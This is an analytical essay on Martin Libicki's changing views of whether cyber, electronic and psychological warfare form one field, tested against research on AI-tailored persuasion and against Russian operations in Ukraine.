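# Martin Libicki on the convergence of cyber, electronic and information warfare

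## Libicki's earlier view: information warfare as separate specialties

Information warfare means seeking an advantage in a conflict by collecting information and degrading what the other side knows or controls. It includes surveillance, electronic warfare, psychological operations and cyber operations. Armed forces have mostly left each to its own specialists, and analysts have argued since the early 1990s over whether they belong together.

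Martin Libicki is an American defence analyst who spent twelve years at the National Defense University, a US military college in Washington, and worked from 1998 to 2016 at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. By July 2016 he held a chair in cyber studies at the US Naval Academy (NSI, 2016). In *What Is Information Warfare?*, Libicki (1995) concluded that information warfare did not exist as a single field. In *The Convergence of Information Warfare*, Libicki (2017) concluded that its elements should increasingly be considered parts of a larger whole.

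### The four elements

Surveillance is the collection of information by sensors and other sources. Soldiers usually class it as part of ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). In one example from the 1995 monograph, JSTARS, an American radar aircraft, detects a group of moving vehicles, and drones then fly in to identify each one.

Electronic warfare uses radio-frequency energy to jam, deceive or disable an opponent's radars, communications or navigation. North Korea has jammed aircraft's satellite navigation signals, and Libicki noted that in 2012 this forced incoming flights to navigate by other means.

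Psychological operations are messages meant to change what people believe, feel or do. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition persuaded many Iraqi soldiers that they would live longer if they abandoned their vehicles. Libicki observed that the coalition's recent destruction of such vehicles helped persuade them.

Cyber operations use access to a computer system to steal information (cyberespionage) or to disrupt the system, corrupt its data or cause damage (cyberattack). Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, was a cyberattack. Its makers had to wait for someone to plug a USB device into a computer inside the plant's closed network. When Libicki wrote his later article, he knew of only one other cyberattack that had caused serious physical destruction, at a German blast furnace.

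### The hope for a unified theory

The Gulf War did much to make information warfare fashionable. American forces had destroyed a good part of Iraq's command structure before the ground offensive, and many people thought this was why the Iraqi army then fought so badly. To explain it, strategists drew on Alvin and Heidi Toffler's *War and Anti-War*, which argued that information technology was turning industrial societies into information societies and that war would change with them. They also drew on Sun Tzu and on John Boyd, an American air force officer who had analysed combat as a contest between cycles of decision. Libicki recalled that many felt there had to be a unified theory that would tie sensors, jamming, propaganda and hacking together. The title of Colonel Richard Szafranski's *A Theory of Information Warfare* reflected this ambition.

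Planners also had practical motives. Berkowitz (1995) pointed out in *Warfare in the Information Age* that an aggressor might find attacks on information systems easier, cheaper and less risky than sabotage or hostage-taking, and that the same methods might give the United States new strategies for the post-Cold War world. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the Secretary of Defense set up an executive board in January 1995 to pursue national goals in the field.

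Information warfare had no settled definition. L. Scott Johnson, a contractor who did analysis for the CIA, found no consistent one in the literature. *Warfare in the Information Age*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, admitted to being "not yet altogether sure what information warfare is".

### Seven forms in 1995

Libicki's monograph, dated August 1995, opens with a war game he had watched in the autumn of 1994. One team played a middle-income country preparing to attack its neighbour, and the other played the United States, the neighbour's ally. Both were to wage information warfare. The American team took this to mean hackers looking for holes in the enemy's computers, while the other team took it to mean manipulation through the media, so neither team's efforts engaged the other's. Because neither side knew how the other's systems were wired, no one could show which moves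 would have worked, or even what success would have meant.

Libicki used the fable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and call it a tree or a rope. He suspected that in information warfare there was no elephant, "only trees and ropes that aspire to become one". He sorted what people were calling information warfare into seven forms and asked whether each was real, whether it was war, and how much it owed to new technology.

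| Form | What it covers | Libicki's verdict in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control warfare | Striking enemy commanders and headquarters, or the links between them and their troops | Real |
| Intelligence-based warfare | Feeding sensor data straight into targeting; hiding from the enemy's sensors | Real |
| Electronic warfare | Jamming radars and communications; making and breaking codes | Real |
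| Psychological warfare | Working on troops, commanders, the national will or a culture | Real against troops and commanders, arguable otherwise |
| Hacker warfare | Attacks on civilian computer systems | Potential |
| Economic information warfare | Cutting a country off from data; dominating knowledge-intensive industries | Potential for the blockade, arguable for the rest |
| Cyberwarfare | Futuristic scenarios, from blackmail with personal files to duels between virtual characters | Potential at best |

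What most people now call cyberwarfare is closest to the monograph's "hacker warfare". In the monograph, "cyberwarfare" was an openly mocking category that included William Gibson's science fiction.

### Why the seven did not make one field

Libicki objected to the concept of information warfare partly because it was too broad. Thomas Rona, an early proponent, had defined it as competition by information means across peace, crisis and war, a definition that Libicki said covers most of what people do. He thought this vagueness did harm because it let any one constituency pass off its specialty as the whole and encouraged planners to assume that the United States could dominate information as it dominated the air.

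Libicki argued that an advantage in information systems differs from air supremacy. A country with air supremacy can fly where it likes and keep the enemy's aircraft on the ground. Better sensors and computers give one side an advantage, but they do not stop the other side's from working, any more than one army's trucks stop another's. Jamming is a partial exception, but even there the defender has the advantage. If a signal that needs 1.2 kilohertz of bandwidth is spread over 120 megahertz, a jammer that does not know where in the band to look must cover 100,000 times the width, and so needs roughly 100,000 times the transmitter power at the same distance.

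If information warfare were a single field, one organization should be able to run it, as a navy runs naval war. Libicki had explored the idea of an "information corps" in an article with Commander Jim Hazlett, and he still saw some sense in one that managed the chain from sensor to weapon. But no military corps could handle more than perhaps half of information warfare, because most psychological warfare, the defence of civilian computers and nearly everything economic lay outside the Defense Department. He also expected such a corps to seek out its enemy counterparts, as tank crews look for tanks, when its real use was to supply and protect information for everyone else. In his shorter *What Is Information Warfare?* (May 1995), a summary written before the monograph came out, he advised against forming a corps until its members understood this supporting role.

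Libicki also inferred that many forms of information warfare would achieve less just as the idea reached its peak of prestige. Computing was moving from a few large machines to many small ones, communications were gaining backup routes, and encryption was improving faster than codebreaking. At the end of the Gulf War, the coalition had more Iraqi communications targets left to hit than at the start, though less important ones, because Iraq turned out to have networks that it may not have known about itself.

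He was most critical of hacker warfare. Hacking had so far been mostly "a high-tech version of car theft and joy-riding", he wrote, and victims could fix the holes that hackers used. If hackers shut down every telephone in the United States for a week, he guessed, the lost output would be far less than in a modest recession, and the public would be more likely to turn on the attacker than to give in. He called hacker warfare "a problem that is not a problem until it is a problem", after which people would deal with it. But he warned that owners might not secure their systems even when they could, and that a long quiet period might leave administrators vulnerable to a broad, coordinated attack.

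Libicki reached his conclusion by elimination. He dismissed information blockades and cyberwarfare as notional and hacker warfare as grossly exaggerated, and he assigned electronic warfare to whatever purpose it served in a given case. That left command-and-control warfare, intelligence-based warfare and psychological operations, each of which could stand as its own discipline. The argument is a good one for 1995, but some parts of it age faster than others. His point that trucks do not stop trucks still holds, but the elimination depends on his judgement that hacking was too immature to matter, which was based on the state of technology at the time.

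Libicki did find one feature that almost every form of information warfare shared. The effect of an attack depended on the details of the target's "architecture", by which he meant its wiring, its software and the habits of the people who used it to make decisions. An attacker who didn't know those details could only guess at what an attack would do, and Libicki thought they were very hard to learn.

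### How the specialties went their own way

Twenty-two years later, Libicki explained the break-up more simply than he had when he argued for it. The elements of information warfare shared the goal of gaining the information advantage, he wrote, but almost nothing else. Surveillance requires expertise in sensors, electronic warfare in emitters, psychological operations in content and cyber operations in code. People who are good at one of these are seldom good at another, and they need different equipment and training. So the surveillance community kept building sharper and longer-ranged systems, electronic warfare specialists returned to protecting aircraft and defeating roadside bombs, and psychological operations specialists went back to refining their messages for more audiences. Cyber operators joined the military space community before getting their own command. He thought that all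 of them had stayed separate "for good reason", and in a note he named the 1995 monograph as his contribution to that outcome.

Libicki's scheme of sensors, emitters, content and code dates from 2017. His earlier monograph relied more on the arguments that the concept was vague, "dominance" was an empty term and the newer forms were weak. The difference matters a little because a shared tool can close a gap between specialists' skills but doesn't clarify a muddled concept. The organisational question was still unsettled in 2018, when the Congressional Research Service's *Information Warfare* described a dispute over whether the Pentagon should lead, given that some people did not want soldiers producing propaganda.

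### Two thefts

In 1995, Libicki considered the theft of personal files under the heading of "information terrorism" and was skeptical of it. He wrote that the difficulty was knowing what to do with the information. Many people would be embarrassed to see their files in public, but that did not make them good targets for blackmail, and the more likely result was anger at whoever had let the files out. He also imagined propaganda that addressed soldiers by name and used details about their families from commercial records. He estimated that a broadcaster spending thirty seconds on each soldier could cover a whole division in a week.

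Two later cases, both of which he cites in 2017, give reason to see such thefts differently. One was the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, two linked thefts announced in 2015 affected about 22.1 million people. Background-investigation records were stolen for 21.5 million of them and personnel records for 4.2 million, with a large overlap. The thieves also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The investigation files included details of drug use, heavy drinking, money troubles and visits to a psychiatrist. According to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, OPM was watching one intruder in May 2014 when a second logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM expelled the first but missed the second, who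 took the files out between July 2014 and March 2015. CCDCOE's *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, cites a 2018 report that John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, had confirmed China's responsibility.

The other case is the hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. According to the special counsel's account in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into the committee's network in April 2016. It had begun hacking the email accounts of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign the month before. In mid-June, around the time the DNC announced the intrusion and blamed the Russian government, the GRU began publishing stolen material through two invented personas, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0. It also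 passed files to WikiLeaks, which released more than 20,000 of the committee's emails and other documents on 22 July. The party's convention opened three days later, according to a Washington Times (2019) report on the special counsel's findings.

### The article of 2017

*The Convergence of Information Warfare* appeared in the Spring 2017 issue of *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. Libicki finished it after the leaks and the presidential election, since one of its notes cites a web page he consulted on 8 December 2016, a month after the vote. A blog post also titled *The Convergence of Information Warfare* (2017) carried the abstract on 1 March.

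Libicki says oddly little about the theft and release of the DNC's documents. He mentions the DNC once as an example of doxing, the publication of private or stolen material to embarrass its owner, alongside the hack of the adultery website Ashley Madison, and again in a list of targets of Russian cyberespionage that includes NATO and the German parliament. Two endnotes also touch on the case, one about the risk of forgeries among the leaked documents and the other about an FBI warning too vague to act on. He never discusses the theft and release together as an attempt to influence an election. His main evidence that states were combining the elements of information warfare comes from Russian operations in Ukraine.

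The leaks of 2016 therefore explain little or none of his change of mind. He still thought that the specialists of 1995 had been right to work separately, but he believed that circumstances had since changed. The biggest change concerned hacking, which he had struck from the list in 1995 as grossly exaggerated. By 2017 he thought that surveillance, propaganda and even some jamming could all start with system compromise, which means controlling a computer or network so that it does what the intruder wants.

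## Why Libicki came to think the elements belong together

Libicki gives three reasons for thinking that the elements of information warfare belong together. They can increasingly use the same technique, the compromise of computers; they suit the same strategic situations; and states, above all Russia, have begun to use them together. He argues that the shared technique partly explains why the elements suit the same situations, which in turn partly explains why states combine them. The first two reasons concern how the tools work, so one can examine them without asking what any state has done.

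### One intrusion, several uses

Suppose hackers working for a government break into a company that sells internet-connected home devices. The company is invented, but *The Convergence of Information Warfare* describes each way the hackers could use it.

Libicki observed that human spies gather information one person at a time, while hackers can take millions of records at once. He added that stealing a collection of data can be much easier than building one, as the theft of American personnel files showed. He expected household devices, phone photographs and drone images to supply many more such collections.

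Analysts can then mine the records for what each person wants or fears and tailor propaganda to that person. American politicians were already doing something similar. Libicki cites a report that Ted Cruz took a position on firework sales in Iowa to sway 60 voters. He argued that in a conflict, such messages may only have to frighten people rather than persuade them, and that when each person receives a different threat, a group loses the solidarity that comes from facing the same one. Hackers can also use the systems they control to deliver the messages. Van Niekerk (2015), in *Convergence of functional areas in information operations*, mentions reports that Israel hacked into voicemail systems to leave messages.

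Hackers who control the devices can also use them for a cyberattack. They can corrupt data, or gather the devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that can knock a website offline. If the devices include cars or drones, hijacking them could injure people. Libicki thought that major industrial plants were taking security more seriously, but that most connected devices would belong to people unable or unwilling to protect them.

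Electronic warfare fits this pattern least. Many household devices transmit by radio, so hijacked ones might jam or deceive receivers that military equipment cannot reach. Libicki says only that hackers can carry out electronic warfare this way "to a partial extent", and even that depends on radios with software-controlled frequencies becoming common. Household transmitters are also weak, so they could not replace the aircraft that jam air-defence radars.

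Van Niekerk's review of 11 publications and 18 news reports gives a rough picture of where the elements overlap. He counted twelve discussions of convergence between cyber operations and electronic warfare, seven between cyber and psychological operations, four between cyber operations and intelligence, and only one between electronic warfare and psychological operations. He concluded that the fields themselves were not converging, although their operations and management might. Libicki's evidence on technique supports a similar conclusion. It suggests that hackers have reason to work closely with each of the other specialists, but that jammers and propagandists have little reason to work with each other.

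The case for a shared technique gets stronger as systems become easier to compromise. In 2026 AI models can search software for flaws faster than human experts can, which makes it easier to find a way in. Defenders can run the same searches and repair what they find, so much depends on who acts first, and the owners of neglected household devices may never act. But an attacker must still learn what the system does, how people use it and how fast they can restore it, which are the things Libicki thought made cyberattacks so unpredictable. AI therefore helps attackers get in more than it helps them control what happens next.

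### Do tailored messages work better?

More boldly, Libicki forecast that analysts might use stolen data to build realistic simulations of individuals, perhaps of most of a population. They would combine many sources with cloud storage, powerful computers and "a dash of artificial intelligence". They could then test how each person would react to an advertisement, a political campaign or a psychological operation. He saw "every reason to believe" that describing individuals precisely would help in writing the messages most likely to move them.

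Language models have made it easy to write a different message for every reader, so researchers can now test whether tailoring helps. The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. In some conversations they gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some versions also used nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence had a much larger effect, raising the average shift from 8.34 points to 10.60.

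*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed at first to show a larger benefit. The researchers had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and gave some of the opponents six facts about the participant, including age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. But that figure mixes the effect of personal data with the effect of arguing against an AI. The relevant comparison is between personalised and ordinary GPT-4, where the researchers first reported a significant difference and then found a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected estimate as a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so the experiment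 was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

Two research teams in 2026 measured what people did with money as well as what they said. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, studied 1,654 American parents. Some read an AI-written letter about climate change from a stranger living in 2050, and others read one that appeared to come from their own child, using the child's name, age and location. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's at raising climate policy support (p = .68) or donations (p = .82). Neither letter did detectably better than a plain factual report.

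Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked people to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading appeals from each charity. Some appeals matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, matched appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, matched appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, a small effect (d = 0.12, or about an eighth of a standard deviation). These figures combine appeals written by people and by AI, so the gain can't be attributed to AI in particular.

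Other research is more favourable to tailoring messages. *Sensed but Not Told*, a paper from November 2026, cites work in which messages matched to personality or values did better than generic ones, but also large studies that found little added value. On balance, the evidence suggests that AI can persuade people quite well without knowing much about them. This weakens one link in Libicki's argument, because propagandists who gain little from personal data have less need for hackers to steal it.

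The experiments did not test his point about fear. They measured persuasion or generosity, and they used opinions and basic demographic facts, which reveal far less than a stolen security file. A message that mentions someone's debts or psychiatric history might frighten them without changing their opinions. The results also do not show whether AI can simulate individuals, since an accurate simulation could still offer little advantage over a good general argument.

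### Four shared traits

Libicki's second ground starts from the ways in which cyber operations differ from kinetic operations, which use physical force. He sets it out as four propositions:

1. Cyber operations differ from kinetic operations in key respects.
2. The other elements of information warfare differ from kinetic operations in similar ways.
3. States can therefore use all of these elements where the differences are an advantage, or where force would be impractical or unwise.
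4. Planners should therefore consider the elements together.

Propositions 1 and 2 describe the tools and can be tested against evidence. Proposition 3 is about what states could do, and proposition 4 is about what they should do. Libicki has in mind differences in four traits.

**Variance** is the difference between the effect an attacker expects and the effect that results. The makers of Stuxnet could not know when someone would carry their program into the Iranian plant. Propaganda is uncertain too, and Libicki recalls the retailer John Wanamaker's complaint that half his advertising money was wasted but he did not know which half. Social media adds to the uncertainty because a message spreads only if its recipients pass it on.

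**Nonlethality** means these tools rarely kill or injure. Libicki wrote in 2017 that no cyberattack had yet hurt anyone, and he considered electronic warfare even more benign. A state can use such tools where casualties would bring condemnation or an overreaction. But the tools can rarely disarm an enemy or make people fear for their lives.

**Ambiguity** is doubt about who is doing what, and why. A defender who finds an intruder in a network may not know whether the intruder came to spy or to cause damage. A transmitter that moves and broadcasts only occasionally is hard to trace, and so is the origin of a rumour.

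**Persistence** is the ability to keep operating under attack. Hackers work alone or in small groups, need little special equipment and can work from almost anywhere. Few people would notice them, because hacking looks like ordinary typing. Libicki thought hackers might even outlast the country they worked for.

These descriptions fit cyber and psychological operations better than they fit the other two elements. Libicki grants that traditional surveillance and electronic warfare are more predictable, and that satellites, jamming equipment on aircraft and mass media outlets lack persistence because an enemy can destroy them. He replies that a force that loses such equipment may be able to replace some of it with hijacked systems. His second reason therefore depends on his first, because jamming and surveillance share the traits of hacking most fully when hackers carry them out.

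### Why variance matters more in battle

In a battle, one action often depends on another. For example, jammers disable a radar so that aircraft can reach a target and return. The pilots gain little if the jamming works better than planned, but they may die if it fails. Libicki concluded that commanders would treat most information warfare as "nice-to-have", apart from the more predictable kinds of jamming and surveillance.

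A campaign against a society can tolerate more failures than a raid can, because its parts need not depend on one another and success in one place can make up for failure elsewhere. If a hypothetical raid needs three cyberattacks to succeed and each has a 70% chance, all three succeed only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the same three attacks are made separately against a society, at least one succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A large campaign is also more predictable than any of its parts. If 100 attacks each have a standard deviation as large as their expected effect, the standard deviation of the total is only a tenth of the expected total.

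Civilians are also easier targets. Their computers have weaker protection, their radio signals seldom resist jamming, and they have not been trained, as soldiers have, to ignore propaganda. So Libicki expected information warfare to be aimed mainly at societies, and kinetic warfare at armed forces.

The arithmetic works only if the attacks succeed or fail independently and their effects add up, and neither is certain. One exposed operation can put defenders on guard against the rest, and people may get used to disruption instead of being worn down by it. An analysis of Russian cyber operations published by Carnegie, a research institute, compares attacks on civilian systems with the bombing of civilian infrastructure in earlier wars, which has seldom forced a society to submit. Libicki acknowledged that there was no evidence yet that a comprehensive campaign could shift the balance of power.

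He compared this kind of conflict to terrorism. Many terrorist plots fail, terrorism kills far fewer people than conventional war, its state sponsors are often unclear, and it can continue for years. Since information warfare needs a highly digitised society as its target, he suggested that one might view it as "terrorism against the rich". The comparison fits all four traits, but terrorists frighten people by killing some of them. Libicki had already said that information warfare can rarely make people fear for their lives, so a campaign may be as unreliable as terrorism without being as frightening.

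### When does combining them pay?

Even if the elements suit the same situations, a state does not necessarily gain by combining them. Libicki argued that where cyberattacks are useful, there is almost always "no good reason not to use other elements". But a planner also needs a reason to use them, and sometimes there are good reasons not to.

Secrecy is the most important of these. When a state publishes stolen documents, the victim learns that its network was breached and may find and expel the intruders, so the state loses a source of intelligence. Jamming can also cut off intelligence, because a jammed network no longer carries the messages that one's own side was intercepting. Libicki recognised part of this problem. He noted that hackers must hide their methods, since exposure usually makes them useless, while influence operations are "ineluctably public". He wrote that it "boggles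 the mind" to imagine the secretive US Cyber Command leading influence operations, though he thought that ignoring their links with hacking would eventually make just as little sense. Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, a debate among scholars of cyber conflict, raise the possibility that cyber operations will become harder to keep secret as they grow in scale.

Combining elements helps most clearly when one supplies what another needs. Libicki imagined an enemy trying to exhaust Americans' will by attacking the computer systems behind their commerce. The enemy might also hack trucks to make them seem unsafe, jam satellite navigation, threaten to publish people's secrets and use online trolls to set Americans against each other. Stolen records would make the threats of exposure credible and give the trolls material. Jamming would add to the disruption, but it does not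 depend on the stolen records and does little to strengthen the threats. Libicki's conclusion is therefore strongest for espionage and psychological operations, and weaker for electronic warfare.

### Cyber conflict as an intelligence contest

On a rival view, many of these activities belong together but are not a kind of warfare. In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that most activity in cyberspace has little to do with force. Rival states are trying to collect and exploit better information, undermine each other's morale and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities, and put intelligence assets in place for a future conflict, all of which spy agencies did long before the internet.

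Rovner's list includes espionage, propaganda and sabotage, so it already joins much of what Libicki wanted to join. But the two men disagree about what these activities have in common. Libicki groups them because they differ from physical force in the same four ways, while those who favour the intelligence view group them because they rely on secrecy and deception. Jon Lindsay, in Chesney and colleagues' roundtable, describes cyber security as a digital form of "secret statecraft". Secrecy and deception explain better than Libicki's four traits why espionage and covert propaganda have so often shared an organisation. The intelligence view also leaves out the open jamming of radars, which fits least well with the rest of Libicki's grouping.

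Lindsay and others also doubt that deception works on a large scale. Important targets are harder to deceive, and each new target may require a new deception. If so, a state would struggle to run the broad campaign Libicki imagined, because each additional operation would take more work and increase the risk of exposure.

Even activities that share a label may not call for the same policy. A 2021 article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, treats both Russian espionage and Russian election interference as intelligence activities, but it suggests stronger defences against the espionage and some form of signalling to Moscow about the interference. The same objection applies to Libicki's broader category.

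Libicki could use two replies from the roundtable. Michael Warner, a historian at US Cyber Command, argues that the internet has removed the old limit on the size of covert operations. By the end of the 2016 election, Russia's Internet Research Agency could reach millions of Americans through social media, and many users unknowingly spread its messages. Cold War radio stations could reach whole countries, but they could not use their listeners to spread messages like this. Warner thinks such a large increase in scale makes these operations different in kind from traditional intelligence work.

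The other reply comes from Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who argue that a state can gain a strategic advantage without coercing anyone, by taking many small gains that its victims do not notice or do not resist. They point to Chinese hackers who stole intellectual property from hundreds or perhaps thousands of American companies, and to North Korea's use of digital theft to resist international sanctions. This is close to Libicki's argument that effects need only accumulate. But their examples support the part of the campaign Libicki describes that steals things better than the part that tries to wear people down, because a thief keeps stolen money and designs, while fear and distrust can fade between attacks.

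## Whether states combine the elements in practice

Libicki's third reason is that states have begun to use the elements together, and his main example is Ukraine. *The Convergence of Information Warfare* lists what Russia did there from 2014. Its hackers knocked Ukrainian websites offline, attacked the power grid and nearly corrupted the reporting of election results. Its forces jammed heavily in combat areas, cut the electronic links between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, and physically destroyed other communications lines. Meanwhile, Russian propaganda targeted the country's Russian speakers.

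Libicki thought Russian theory explained this practice. He quoted Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian armed forces, who described the Russian idea of information warfare as "all-encompassing" and not limited to wartime. He also quoted Dmitry Adamsky, a scholar of Russian strategy, who described an "informational struggle" with a technological and a psychological side. Its purpose is to give an enemy a false picture of reality, so that the enemy acts predictably, and to make the population stop resisting.

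Libicki offers less evidence for his other cases, North Korea and China. North Korea attacked South Korea's banks, media companies and national identification system, which might cost $1 billion to replace. It also jammed satellite navigation and sent propaganda into the South. China merged its network and electronic warfare with its space and surveillance work in late 2015, though Libicki considered its approach more tactical than Russia's.

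### Using several tools or coordinating them

A state's hackers, jammers and propagandists may each do their usual work against the same enemy in a conflict without coordinating. They coordinate only if someone times or designs one operation to help another.

Most of Libicki's evidence shows only that states use several of these tools, not that they coordinate them. Nothing in it suggests that North Korea's hackers knew when its jammers were on, and China's merger shows only how its forces are organised. Doctrine shows what officers want to do, which they may not achieve. Crimea is the strongest evidence of coordination, because jamming and cut cables together separated the peninsula from Ukrainian news and communications, which would have left Russian broadcasters with less competition.

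Libicki might reply that the effects of a campaign against a society are "cumulative rather than coordinated". But then his third reason establishes only that Russia uses every tool it has, as large states at war usually do. A case for reorganising armed forces should show that one element at least sometimes depends on another.

### The invasion of 2022

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, GRU hackers attacked a satellite internet network owned by Viasat, an American company. They flooded it with traffic, broke into the part that manages customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of customers across Europe lost their connections. The Ukrainian army and police used the network.

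Russian forces were also jamming Ukrainian radio and satellite links. Commanders who defended Kyiv said the jamming stopped them from flying drones or contacting soldiers at the front. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications" but later said the army had used Viasat only as a backup. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, thought it plausible that the hack worsened the effects of the jamming, since a backup matters most when the main links are failing. If so, this is the clearest known case of Russian hackers and jammers working to a single plan.

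Bateman, writing for Carnegie, compared the effects of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine with those of missiles and shells, and found little sign that the two were coordinated after the opening days. By Microsoft's count, Russian hackers made destructive attacks on 22 Ukrainian organisations in the first week, on about three a week over the next five weeks, and on about one a week by mid-April. The best later candidate for coordination was in the city of Dnipro, where destructive malware hit a government agency on 11 March, the day of the first major air strikes there. These attacks may have been meant to prepare for a ground assault, but Russia never made one. Other apparent matches look like coincidence. Hackers tried to disrupt the power company DTEK on 1 July while Russian forces were shelling one of its plants, but those forces had also shelled the plant in April and did so again later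 in July and in August.

Levite (2023), in *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting*, doubts that the difficulty is only Russian. Hackers supporting an attack must match its timing, place and purpose, and they need a long time to prepare. They cannot easily change their plans when the battle changes, and the more people they tell, the more likely the secret is to get out. Russia also had problems of its own. Analysts cited by Kerr (2023) in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, a review for the US defence research organisation CNA, point to rivalry between Russia's intelligence agencies and the lack of a unified cyber command.

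These findings are weaker evidence against Libicki than they may seem, because they mainly concern coordination between hacking and physical force, which he had expected to be poor. He claimed that the elements of information warfare would combine with one another, so cases in which hackers helped jammers, spies or propagandists are more relevant.

### Hackers, propagandists and lists of names

Hackers did help propagandists, but on a small scale. In March 2022 they broke into a Ukrainian television channel to spread a fake video in which President Zelensky called on Ukrainians to surrender. Few of its details were convincing, and Ukrainians quickly exposed it. The same month, Ukrainian intelligence found a network of hijacked devices that had sent about 5,000 propaganda text messages to soldiers and police. Russia had been sending such texts since 2014, often through fake phone masts, a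 method that requires no hacking. When Bateman wrote, the CyberPeace Institute, which records attacks on civilians, had documented only five cases of hackers stealing and publishing Ukrainian data, compared with 63 in which Russia was the victim.

Stolen personal data may have mattered more. Giles (2023) writes in *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, that Russian troops entered Ukrainian towns with the names, telephone numbers and addresses of officials, journalists, activists and veterans they meant to arrest or kill. Bateman notes that hackers had broken into Ukraine's interior ministry and taken a national car insurance database shortly before the invasion. Libicki had feared something similar from the theft of whole collections of records, though the harms he described, embarrassment and anxiety, were much milder. It is uncertain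 how much the hackers contributed, because Russia also had informers and public sources, and its soldiers often chose their victims at random.

Giles concludes that the war confirmed Russia's "holistic and integrated" approach to information, even though many of its attacks failed. In CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, researchers at the Washington institute doubted that Russia had integrated cyber and conventional operations successfully. The two findings are compatible because Giles is describing how Russia plans and thinks, while the CSIS team was looking at what its operations achieved. Kerr found the same split in the wider debate, where network defenders count attacks and see a huge campaign, while outside analysts look for battlefield results and see few. Libicki quoted Giles on Russian doctrine, so Giles's agreement with him is not independent support.

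All these studies depend on public information. Ukraine has reason to hide its losses, technology companies have reason to advertise the threats they stop, and much of the technical evidence is secret. As of early November 2022, Bateman knew of no power cut that hackers had caused during the war. A year later, the security firm Mandiant reported in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that GRU hackers had caused one on 10 October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. The timing could again be coincidence, but this is a better candidate for a coordinated attack than anything in Dnipro. Only a few people knew of it when the first assessments came out.

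### Jamming and drones

Electronic warfare has had a clearer effect on the fighting in Ukraine than hacking. Levite observes that Russia gives it a far higher priority than cyber operations and sends mobile jamming units with all its major formations. In 2022 Russian troops stopped Ukrainian drones by jamming their signals or tracing their operators' transmissions. Bateman cites field researchers who found no reports of anyone hacking the drones.

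The contest has grown with the number of drones. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025) estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Yet 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by video, failed to reach it. Jamming is one reason, along with pilot skill and conditions at the front. Both armies have responded to jamming with drones that receive the pilot's commands through a trailing optical fibre, so there is no radio link to jam.

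Libicki suggested that hackers might one day take over household radios and use them as jammers. In Ukraine, specialists have fought the main contest with transmitters, receivers and now cable, and have needed little from hackers. His 1995 view of electronic warfare as a separate craft fits this better than his 2017 view.

### Is society the softer target?

The record on hacking fits Libicki's forecast that states would aim information warfare mainly at societies and physical force mainly at armies. Using Ukrainian government and Microsoft reports, the CSIS researchers counted 47 Russian cyber incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022. Of these, 59.6% hit private targets, 31.9% civilian government and 8.5% (four incidents) the military. The shares were almost the same in 2000–2020, at 57%, 32% and 11%. Documented attacks became more frequent with the invasion but less severe on average.

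The military share is probably too low, since armies do not publish their breaches. The share also does not show that hackers preferred civilians, who may have been the only targets they could reach. This distinction hardly matters for Libicki's purpose, because being easier to reach is much of what he meant by "softer".

The rest of Libicki's forecast fits the war in Ukraine poorly. Soldiers faced heavy jamming, and missile strikes badly affected civilians. In November 2022, Zelensky said recent strikes had left 4.5 million people without electricity, far more than any cyberattack on the grid had. A state willing to bomb power stations has little need for less violent ways to affect the public.

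### Does it work?

The CSIS team found no Ukrainian concession in response to Russian cyber operations, either before the invasion or in its first months. Across all of Russia's rivals between 2000 and 2020, only one of 113 incidents led to a political concession. In 2017, Libicki found evidence lacking that a comprehensive campaign can shift the balance of power, and the war has not supplied it. The CSIS researchers think that Russian propaganda has done better in Africa and other parts of the Global South, but they describe the campaigns without measuring how much opinions changed.

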